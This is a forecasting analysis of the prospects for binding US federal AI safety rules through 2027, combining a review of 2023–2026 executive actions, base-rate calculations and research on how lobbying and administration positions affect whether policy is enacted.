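Trump's order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband funding for states with "onerous" AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Justice Department set up a task force for the lawsuits in January 2026, according to the State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*. It has also joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If these efforts succeed, AI developers will have fewer legal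 duties.

The order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the National Security Agency decide which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The "Binding Operational Directives" mentioned in the order are for federal agencies' own computer systems. Section 3(c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

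However, that clause covers only its own section, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later Commerce used one of those powers to impose the license requirement. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. On 26 June Commerce let about 100 vetted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, it lifted them altogether but reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments.

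Near the end of the month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organizations vetted by the White House. OpenAI had not planned this limit but agreed to it at the White House's request. No law required OpenAI to agree, so the request doesn't count as a binding rule, though OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused.

The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary too. On the same day, Trump signed the order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. The order places no obligations on private parties and has no penalties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can adopt. At the event, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles,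 *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of problems "will not be tolerated", but that the first meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The charter calls for better responses "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates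 in AI*.

That phrase rules out waiting for Congress but still allows use of the Defense Production Act. If Trump wanted to make Michael's reporting system compulsory, he could invoke the Act, as Biden's order did. This is probably the most likely route to a binding order in 2027, and February is the natural time to look for one.

Since then, the administration has limited itself to cooperating with model developers and issuing rules about chips. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November Commerce restricted Chinese AI developers' rental of advanced chips through overseas data centers. On 2 December three security agencies warned that new models had made discoveries affecting some current cryptography. Their statement set no technical requirements or deadlines, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

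| Date | Act | Legal power used | Safety duty on a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Oct 2023 | Order requiring reports on the most powerful models | Defense Production Act | Yes, for 448 days |
| Jan 2025 | Commerce rule on exporting model files | Export control law | No, withdrawn before companies had to comply |
| 11 Dec 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Control of federal agencies | No |
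| 2 June 2026 | Order on pre-release review | Control of federal agencies | No, voluntary |
| 12 June 2026 | Directive on two Anthropic models | Export control law | Yes, for one company and 18 days |
| Late June 2026 | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None | No |
| 29 Sept 2026 | Accord and "super intelligence" order | None over companies | No |
| 16 Nov 2026 | Commerce rule on renting chips | Export control law | No, concerns Chinese access to chips |

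### A yearly rate from two events

The table lists two acts that bound a frontier developer in the 3.93 years from the start of 2023 to 4 December 2026. If such acts occur at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in the next year is 1 − e^(−λ). Here λ is 2/3.93, or 0.51, which gives a 40% chance.

It is better to count the two acts separately, though, because one was a general duty that followed from an executive order and the other was a directive to a single company. Each kind of act has happened once, so for each kind λ is 0.25 and the yearly chance is 22%.

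A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for λ runs from 0.006 to 1.4, so the yearly chance could be from 0.6% to 76%. Counting both acts together still leaves a range of 6% to 84%. Counting from 2017 lowers the estimate for each kind of act from 22% to about 10%. Adding the withdrawn rule on model files as a third event since 2023 would raise the combined chance from 40% to 53%.

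With so little data, evidence about the current president should count for more than the average. Biden signed the only binding order. Trump revoked it, and his own order on frontier models disclaims mandatory licensing. In July his outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the administration would not require formal licenses, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Vance took the same position in September. If a president's team makes such statements before 20% of the years in which he signs a binding order and before 80% of the years in which he doesn't, the odds are multiplied by one quarter, which lowers the probability from 22% to about 7%. The multiplier applies only once because Krishnan and Vance were expressing the same policy.

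The same statements are weaker evidence about directives to single companies, since Commerce issued one just after Trump had signed the disclaimer. The current administration issued the only such directive, which is a reason to estimate more than 22%. But it has not issued another in the five months since, despite several widely reported incidents, and companies that remember the June directive may now comply when officials just ask. These considerations roughly cancel, so 22% remains reasonable.

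If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.93 × 0.78, or about 27%. The true figure is probably a little lower, because an alarming event could lead to both in the same year.

### What a trial balloon is worth

A trial balloon is a plan that officials let the public hear about before committing to it, partly to see who objects. In early May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was discussing an order to have the government review AI models before release. A White House official called talk of an order "speculation". Within days Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, confirmed that officials were studying a vetting system and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug can be sold.

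The play-money market that copies the Metaculus question, on which a binding order would count, rose 12.4 points to about 31%, roughly doubling the odds. The trader who went from 12% to 45%, partly because of this news, multiplied the odds by 6.

Whether 2 or 6 was the better multiplier depends on how often officials suggest mandatory rules that they never issue. If such talk precedes 80% of binding orders, a multiplier of 6 would require it to occur in only 13% of the periods that end without one. A figure of 40% is more plausible, because administrations discuss far more rules than they issue, and it gives the multiplier of 2 that the market used.

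News coverage also mixed the question of whether Trump would sign an order with the question of whether the order would be mandatory, and a forecaster should have kept them apart. Suppose that in early May someone put the chance of a signing at 70% and the chance that a signed order would be binding at 30%, which makes the chance of a binding order 21%. Then the draft leaked to Politico. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the draft asked for up to 90 days of access to new models, but companies would not have had to take part, and it had a clause against mandatory licensing. If the text cuts the second figure to 2%, even a certain signing gives only a 2% chance of a binding order by that route. By the time news outlets were preparing readers for a signing on the afternoon of 21 May, a forecaster who had read the draft should have been less confident of a Yes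 than two weeks before.

Trump called the signing off that day, after objections from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks. He said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. His hesitation over a voluntary review suggests he is unlikely to sign a compulsory one soon afterwards. The version he signed on 2 June was nearly identical except that it cut the 90 days to 30, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that some in the industry had wanted 14.

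Hassett's words were good evidence that an order was coming, but not of what it would contain. Floating a strict proposal in public can even make it less likely to be adopted, because opponents learn of it while they can still appeal to the president. Forecasters should apply only a modest multiplier for reports about what officials are studying, and wait for a leaked text before making a large change.

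Polymarket's thinly traded contract had also fallen by the day after the signing. But executive orders don't count under its terms, so the voluntary order could justify the fall only if it made a bill less likely.

The signed order had some value as evidence about the future. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that it builds lasting institutions, including classified benchmarks and a review period. Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials were working out the review process by August, with many details still confidential. A later president who wanted mandatory testing would already have the tests and the definition of a covered model, but would still need a statute to compel companies to take part.

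This administration compelled a developer within ten days of 2 June, when a forecaster might have concluded that it never would. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* says the administration "reached past that executive order" for its export control powers. Officials' earlier statements about licensing predicted the general rules they would write fairly well, but not how they would treat one company in what they saw as an emergency. Officials did not test the idea in public before sending that letter.

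### Courts and the life of an order

A court can block an order that goes beyond the powers Congress has granted. In the classic case, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman in 1952, eight weeks after he ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Courts don't always rule that quickly, and Trump revoked Biden's order before any court had decided whether the Defense Production Act allowed the government to require reports on AI safety.

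The Anthropic directive had obvious weaknesses. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that Commerce cited a regulation about military and intelligence uses in specific countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. The letter didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. Commerce had a better argument under a law allowing "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

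Anthropic negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a legal software firm with developers in Canada, sued the government over what it called "existential" harm. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, which left little for a judge to stop. Export control law also exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency. A challenger instead has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder.

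Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk during a dispute over guardrails. One federal judge called the label "Orwellian", but an appeals court denied a motion by the company in April, so a developer can't count on quick relief even when one judge is sympathetic.

A question about whether the government will adopt a binding measure can resolve Yes on the day of signing, whatever a judge decides later. Lawsuits therefore matter more to a question about whether a measure will be in force on a certain date, for which the forecaster also has to allow for revocation and negotiated withdrawal. The two probabilities can differ greatly. If directives like Anthropic's arrive at a rate of 0.25 a year and last 18 days each, there is a 22% chance of seeing at least one during a year but only about a 1% chance that one is in force on any given day.

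## What studies of lobbying find about the chance of enactment

Lobbying made almost no measurable difference to the average energy proposal's chance of enactment in one Congress, but it may have cut one prominent climate bill's chance from 55% to 42%. Both estimates depend on a model of how companies decide what to spend. A third study, based on interviews, found little connection between money and success overall, though groups defending an existing policy did better when they had more resources than their opponents. Forecasters can turn these results into odds multipliers, but one that suits a prominent bill would be much too strong for an ordinary provision.

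### Why spending and results can't simply be compared

Comparing how often opposed and unopposed policies pass can give a misleading estimate of the effect of opposition. Among the 2007–08 energy proposals that Kang studied, Congress enacted 8.4% of the policies on which only supporters lobbied and 13.8% of those on which both sides lobbied, as if lobbying against a policy helped it pass. Congress enacted none of the 78 policies on which none of the main energy groups lobbied.

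The likely explanation is that companies lobby hardest when a decision is close. Few will pay to stop a proposal that will die in committee anyway. Spending and a bill's prospects therefore affect each other, and a simple comparison can't separate the two effects. A researcher could solve this by finding something that changes how much companies spend but has no other effect on the bill. Economists call this an instrumental variable, and Kang writes that a suitable one is very hard to find.

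The records are also incomplete. American companies must report how much they spent on lobbying in total and which bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. A company that reports $1 million and lists ten bills may have spent nearly all of it on one.

Single cases are little help either. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign to end a 3% tax on phone bills. Nearly 100 groups, from phone companies to consumer organizations, wanted to abolish the tax, and nobody organized to defend it. The House voted for repeal in May 2000 with only two members against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, and the president vetoed a spending bill that might have included the repeal, for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus was gone, and repeal no longer had a chance. A forecaster who had counted the lobbyists on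 each side would have been wrongly confident of repeal.

### Resources and success on 98 issues

Baumgartner and colleagues followed a random sample of 98 issues, which avoids the bias of studying famous cases, and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They treated everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one "side", whether or not they worked together, and counted 214 sides. For each side, they built an index of resources from ten measures, including lobbying spending, campaign contributions, membership and the number of former officials it employed as lobbyists.

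The correlation between a side's resources and its success was 0.08 after two years and also after four, which means resources accounted for 0.6% of the variation in success. The strongest correlation for any single resource was 0.18, or about 3% of the variation. That resource was allies among committee leaders and senior agency officials, which money doesn't directly buy. On the 64 issues where the researchers could compare lobbying budgets, the side that spent more won 52% of the time.

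One reason for these low numbers is that rich organizations often had poor allies, and all members of a side win or lose together. Phone companies, for example, needed consumer groups to make their tax campaign look like more than self-interest. Opposing sides also tend to have similar resources. The correlation between the resources of those who wanted change and those who opposed it was at least 0.40, so few contests were lopsided enough to make an effect of money easy to see.

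One side had a large advantage on only 19 issues. Those who wanted change had it on 12 of them, and policy changed on five (42%), about the same rate as in the 61 more even contests (26, or 43%). Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage on the other seven, and policy changed on one. This hints that money is more useful for blocking policy change than for achieving it, but if the true rate were 43%, there would still be about a one in eight chance of seeing at most one change in seven issues.

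Resources mattered more in the researchers' statistical model, which also accounted for support and opposition from officials. Moving a policy's defenders from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised their chance of keeping it for two years from 76% to 94%. The same move for challengers raised their chance of getting at least some change from 17% to 32%. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and had vanished for challengers. Even if resources mostly affect when a policy changes rather than whether it does, they matter a great deal to a one-year forecast, because a bill that passes a year late resolves the question No.

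These results probably miss some of money's effect. Existing policy reflects earlier lobbying, so a rich industry may have little left to ask for. Money can also reduce a legislator's effort without changing his vote. One lobbyist described a close ally in Congress who voted the way the lobbyist wanted on a bill but would not press colleagues to do the same, because he wanted to raise money from high-tech companies.

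The research team later revisited the same issues to see whether the winners were still winning and whether business had gained on citizen groups. The abstract of their paper, *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* (Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues), gives no results.

### When the president or an agency takes a side

The administration's position predicted outcomes much better than money did. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of an existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. Challengers had a 24% chance of success when the administration was not defending the existing policy, and a 6% chance when it was. Part of this gap is probably selection, since presidents may choose fights they expect to win. The administration took an active part in only about a third of the issues.

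Presidents can also reverse lobbyists' victories in Congress. Drug companies opposed a proposal to let manufacturers make generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying a license fee, and they had more resources than the patient and human rights groups supporting it. Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill, but President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order.

Lobbying over an agency rule can fail for years and then succeed after an election, as it did in a dispute over mining. In 1997 the Interior Department's top lawyer limited mines to one ore-processing site per claim. Mining companies asked Congress to overturn the limit and won in the Senate but not in the House. By the end of 1999 they had won only an exemption for one proposed mine in Washington State. After George W. Bush became president in 2001, his appointees at the department rescinded the limit.

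Agencies can be strong allies for the weaker side. Leech and colleagues describe a long campaign by banks to restrict credit unions, nonprofit lenders owned by their members. Banks had far more money, but credit unions had a friendly public image and a federal regulator whose job was to keep them financially sound, and they often won.

A forecaster can't use these cases to estimate a multiplier for agency rules. The sample also probably had too few agency-only disputes, because many of the lawyers and engineers who work on such rules don't register as lobbyists.

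### Kang's contest model

Kang dealt with the measurement problem by modeling the companies' decisions. She grouped 42 large energy companies and trade associations into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. For each of 538 policies, a coalition first decides whether to lobby and then how much to spend. It loses the money whether it wins or not, so economists call this an all-pay contest. The chance of enactment is:

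p = (π + F) / (1 + F + A)

Here π is the chance of enactment if nobody lobbies, F is the lobbying effort of the policy's supporters and A is that of its opponents. To calculate A, the model raises each opposing coalition's spending to the power 0.29, adds the results and multiplies the sum by 0.000163, the estimated effectiveness of opponents. The model calculates F the same way from supporters' spending, with an effectiveness of 0.0000067. Because the power is well below 1, a coalition that spends ten times as much only about doubles its contribution to F or A.

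Nobody reports spending on individual policies, so Kang had to infer it. She assumed that each coalition keeps spending until an extra dollar brings it only a dollar of expected benefit. She combined this assumption with each coalition's total spending, the policies it lobbied on and the policies that passed to estimate how effective lobbying was and how much each policy was worth.

On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42. The largest effect on any policy in the data was 0.4 points. When both sides lobbied, about 20% of their effects canceled out, so the average effect would have been tiny even without this canceling.

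Kang also calculated the effect of one coalition lobbying alone. If a policy is certain to pass and a lone opponent spends $3 million, A is 0.012 and the chance of enactment falls to 1/1.012, or 98.8%. The confidence interval for this 1.2-point drop includes zero. The same spending causes a smaller drop if the policy starts at 8.4%, the average enactment rate in her data, lowering its chance only to 8.3%. A lone supporter who spends $3 million can raise a policy's chance from zero to 0.05%.

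Lobbying is still profitable because the policies are worth so much. The average policy was worth more than $500 million to each coalition, and $802 million to the coal coalition. Changing the chance of an $802 million policy by 0.1 percentage points is worth $802,000, while the coal coalition spent an average of about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on. Kang estimated average returns of 137% to 152%. A forecaster who sees heavy spending on a bill can conclude that companies have a lot to gain or lose, but not that the spending has changed the bill's chances much.

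The size of the average effect was robust to changes in Kang's assumptions, ranging from 0.02 to 0.34 points across five alternatives. The difference between supporters and opponents is less certain, since it disappeared when she used another formula for the chance of enactment. Her main model also predicted that Congress would enact 5.4% of the policies on which nobody lobbied, but Congress enacted none of them.

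Kang's estimates cover only what happens after a proposal appears in a bill. They don't cover lobbying that keeps legislators from introducing a proposal, or advertising and campaigns that mobilize voters. She therefore warns against concluding that a ban on lobbying would leave policy unchanged.

### Share prices, a prediction market and a climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. The House passed it in June 2009, and the Senate gave up on a similar bill in July 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against Waxman-Markey, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. In 2007 and 2008, the whole energy sector reported spending $608 million on lobbying across all issues.

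The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated how this lobbying affected the bill's chances. They needed to know how much each company stood to gain or lose, but companies' own statements about this may be unreliable (DeSmog, *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds*, 2019). Meng had already developed a way to infer it from market prices in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (2014). The full method has five steps.

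1. Find the probability. Take the daily price of a contract on Intrade, a prediction market, that paid out if a cap-and-trade law passed.
2. Relate it to share prices. If investors give a law a 40% chance, a company's share price should be 40% of what the shares would be worth with the law plus 60% of what they would be worth without it.
3. Calculate the gain or loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contract rises from 40 to 50 cents and a company's shares fall by 0.5% more than the rest of the market would explain. If 10 points of probability cost 0.5%, the law itself would cost about 5%. Meng based his estimates on days with heavy trading and major political news.
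4. Match the result to lobbying records. Companies with more to gain or lose from the bill spent more on lobbying over it.
5. Apply a contest model. As in Kang's study, a company should stop spending when another dollar of lobbying adds only a dollar of expected value. What it has at stake and what it spends therefore indicate how effective its lobbying is. Removing the estimated effect of all the companies gives the bill's chance without lobbying.

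Meng estimated that the bill would cost companies listed on US stock markets $150 billion, or about 1% of their value. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, puts the bill's chance of enactment at 55% without lobbying and 42% with it. Companies that expected to gain from the bill spent more in total, but those that expected to lose lobbied more effectively.

The odds fell from 55/45 (1.22) to 42/58 (0.72), so the multiplier is about 0.6. Applied to a bill with a 10% chance, it gives a chance of about 6%.

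The estimate does not show that lobbying caused the bill to fail. EmLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, by Meng, lists other common explanations, including the Democrats' loss of a filibuster-proof Senate majority and President Obama's decision to put health care first. By the study's figures, the bill had a 45% chance of failing without lobbying and a 58% chance with it. If lobbying only turned successes into failures, the chance that it caused the bill's failure is 13/58, or 22%.

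#### How far to trust the estimate

Meng acknowledged that the Intrade contract was more thinly traded than those in similar earlier studies. A single uninformed trader who moved the price would distort every company's estimated gain or loss. Meng checked transaction records for the influence of large traders and low volume, and his main result held, though he could not rule out some bias.

Two other tests support his estimates of gains and losses. The bill would have given free permits to some industries that spent more than 5% of the value of their output on energy, and companies entitled to them gained relative to others. The bill would also have let Americans trade permits with Europe from 2012. When its prospects improved, the price of European permits for 2012 fell, and it responded differently from the price of permits for 2011.

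Neither test checks the last step, from spending to the chance of enactment. Traders bet on the bill while companies were lobbying over it, so the 55% chance without lobbying comes entirely from the model.

That step also depends on a result that changed between versions of the study. Meng's 2014 draft found equal returns to lobbying for companies that would gain from the bill and companies that would lose, as a theory by the economist Gary Becker predicted. *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) found that the losers lobbied more effectively. The draft used the lobbying data to estimate how much the bill would cost companies that had no share price, which required only the size of what they had at stake, not whether it was a gain or a loss. The published paper had to separate winners from losers to find the net effect of lobbying on the bill. A change in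 the data or the formula could explain the new result, but the change of purpose alone doesn't show which version is right.

Those who stood to gain from the bill spent more, so if a dollar had worked equally well for both sides, lobbying would probably have raised the bill's chances, and the multiplier would be above 1. In Kang's main model, opponents are also more effective, but that result depended on her formula. The interviews by Baumgartner and colleagues are better evidence for this difference. They did not use a contest model, and an advantage in resources still helped defenders of existing policy more than challengers.

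### How 0.05 points and 13 points can both be right

Competition between rival lobbyists can't explain why the climate figure is more than 200 times Kang's. Both figures are net effects that include lobbying for and against, and only about 20% of the effects canceled out in Kang's data.

This is mostly because Waxman-Markey was far from an average policy. In *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, Baumgartner and Leech (2001) used more than 19,000 lobbying reports to study a random sample of 137 issues. The top 5% of issues attracted over 45% of the lobbying, and the bottom half attracted less than 3%. The median issue involved 15 groups, while eight issues involved more than 300. An average over hundreds of policies therefore mainly describes proposals that few people outside an industry hear about.

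The effect of lobbying also depends on the starting probability. Multiplying the odds by 0.6 lowers a 55% chance by 13 points, an 8.4% chance by about 3 points, and a 1% chance by 0.4 points. The climate bill started near 50%, where the same change in odds moves the probability most.

Applying Kang's formula to the climate bill roughly tests whether the scale of spending explains the rest. If a single opponent had spent the whole $700 million, a 55% chance of enactment would have fallen to 52%. If four equal opponents had shared the spending, it would have fallen to 48%, because returns diminish separately for each coalition. These calculations go far beyond the spending in Kang's data, and they exaggerate the opposition because much of the money came from supporters. Even so, Kang's estimates are consistent with an effect of several points on a bill this large, although not the full 13.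 The corresponding multipliers are about 0.9 and 0.7, so 0.6 is better treated as a strong effect than as a typical one for a major bill.

| Comparison | Chance of enactment or change | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One opponent spends $3 million on an average policy, from Kang | 8.4% to 8.3% | 0.99 |
| All lobbying on Waxman-Markey, from Meng and Rode | 55% to 42% | 0.6 |
| Defenders move from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resources, from Baumgartner and colleagues | 24% to 6% | 0.2 |
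| Challengers make the same move | 17% to 32% | 2.3 |
| Administration defends existing policy | 24% to 6% | 0.2 |
| Administration pushes for change | 12% to 71% | 18 |

The last four multipliers look stronger than the climate estimate, but they come from comparisons between different issues. A side may have more resources because organizations like to join a campaign that is already winning. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile is also a large change, from well behind the opposition to well ahead of it. These figures help forecasters judge how a contest stands, but they would greatly exaggerate the effect of hiring a few more lobbyists.

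The full 0.6 multiplier suits only an estimate that leaves out lobbying, because it is the ratio of a heavily lobbied bill's odds to the odds of the same bill without any lobbying. Base rates come from a Congress that companies lobby all the time. Kang's 8.4%, for example, already includes any effect of the energy industry's lobbying. Multiplying the odds from such a base rate by 0.6 would count ordinary lobbying twice.

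## The AI industry's lobbying, and how to enter it in a forecast

The AI industry's lobbying justifies only a small adjustment to a base rate. Spending is growing fast but appears no heavier than the energy lobbying in Kang's data. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies spending more, now favor federal safety rules. Lobbying has had a clearer influence on what AI laws contain than on whether they pass. For 2027, a forecaster could reasonably multiply the odds of any federal safety statute by about 1.1 and the odds of a strict one by about 0.7.

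### Federal lobbying

Companies report their federal lobbying every three months. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars, for all subjects and not only AI.

| Company | Jul–Sep 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 7.1 | Nearly 6 | 5.9 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.6 | About 3 | – |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
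| Anthropic | Just over 1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | No more than 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Most of the 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and those for the first half of 2026 from Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions armies of lobbyists* (2026) and Issue One's *lobbying disclosures reveal big tech spends more than 226000 per day* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's latest total, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the latest for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter on lobbying, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

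Small changes in these totals mean little. Nvidia counts its spending under a definition in the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. The table shows Nvidia's spending rising 72% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but Infobae puts the rise at 53.5%. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, calculated that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent $7.5 million in the third quarter, but the companies declared a total of only $5.8 million.

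The six companies spent about $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, or $18 million a quarter. The energy sector averaged $76 million a quarter in 2007 and 2008, before adjusting for inflation, but that figure covers a whole industry, so the comparison understates AI lobbying. Using a wider measure, Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, or about $32 million a quarter. That total leaves out companies' own lobbying staff, but it doesn't suggest that AI lobbying is much heavier than energy lobbying was.

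Counts of lobbyists make the pressure look greater. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI in 2025. But it counted anyone whose filing mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers even once, so the figure measures how many industries care about AI policy, not how hard they fight safety rules.

Companies must list the subjects they lobby on, but not which side they take. In the third quarter, Anthropic's list included children's online safety, chip exports and who pays for data centers' electricity. OpenAI's included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and copyright. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that declared spending doesn't show that any decision changed.

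### What each side wants

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed considerably. In March 2025 it proposed relief from regulation in exchange for cooperating with the government, according to Exame. On 9 September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements. He also promised to support some state safety laws and to help build global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

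OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light federal regulation. His donation is not company policy, but it makes OpenAI's statement weaker evidence of how hard the company would fight for a strict bill. Anthropic itself supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

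The other four companies have wider interests. Nvidia's main concern is chip exports. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) found that Google lobbied on at least a dozen federal bills about AI and children's online safety in late 2025. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that early in 2026 Microsoft lobbied on issues that included tax, software patents and AI in education, while Meta's issues included privacy and encryption. Much of this spending would continue even if Congress stopped considering AI safety.

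The industry's most consistent demand is for one national standard in place of state laws. In November 2025, Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for such a standard (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Several companies can therefore support a federal duty and still oppose a particular bill because it leaves stricter state duties in place.

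Safety groups disagree about how much to ask for. In September more than two dozen groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the details of its voluntary testing framework. Lau and colleagues report that a November plan from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, went further, calling for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. General support for "AI safety" therefore overstates support for any one of these proposals.

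### Election spending

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled. Public First, the network that Anthropic helps fund, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

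The success rates of 85% and 59% are weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future spent most of its money on candidates who were already likely to win. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The most expensive loss was by Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to the network, put $4.8 million into her race through two campaign arms.

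Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are unknown. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had some success in the early primaries. It spent $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans, all of whom won or reached a runoff, and over $1 million on Melissa Bean, a Democrat who won in Illinois (Fox News, *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*).

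Leading the Future won its best-known victory in June, when Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for the House. It spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. The side with less money won, so the race is poor evidence that spending decides primaries. But it showed other legislators that sponsoring an AI safety law could bring millions of dollars in attack ads.

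That threat looked weaker by November. Employee protests over the Bores race led Brockman to withdraw a second planned donation of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't give again. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. In exit polls, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

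Money from Leading the Future also doesn't reliably identify opponents of safety rules. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out for state AI regulation. It also supported Jay Obernolte in his June primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Seven weeks later, he introduced the FRONTIER Act. A forecaster who counted all 41 winners as votes against a federal safety bill would be wrong about some of them.

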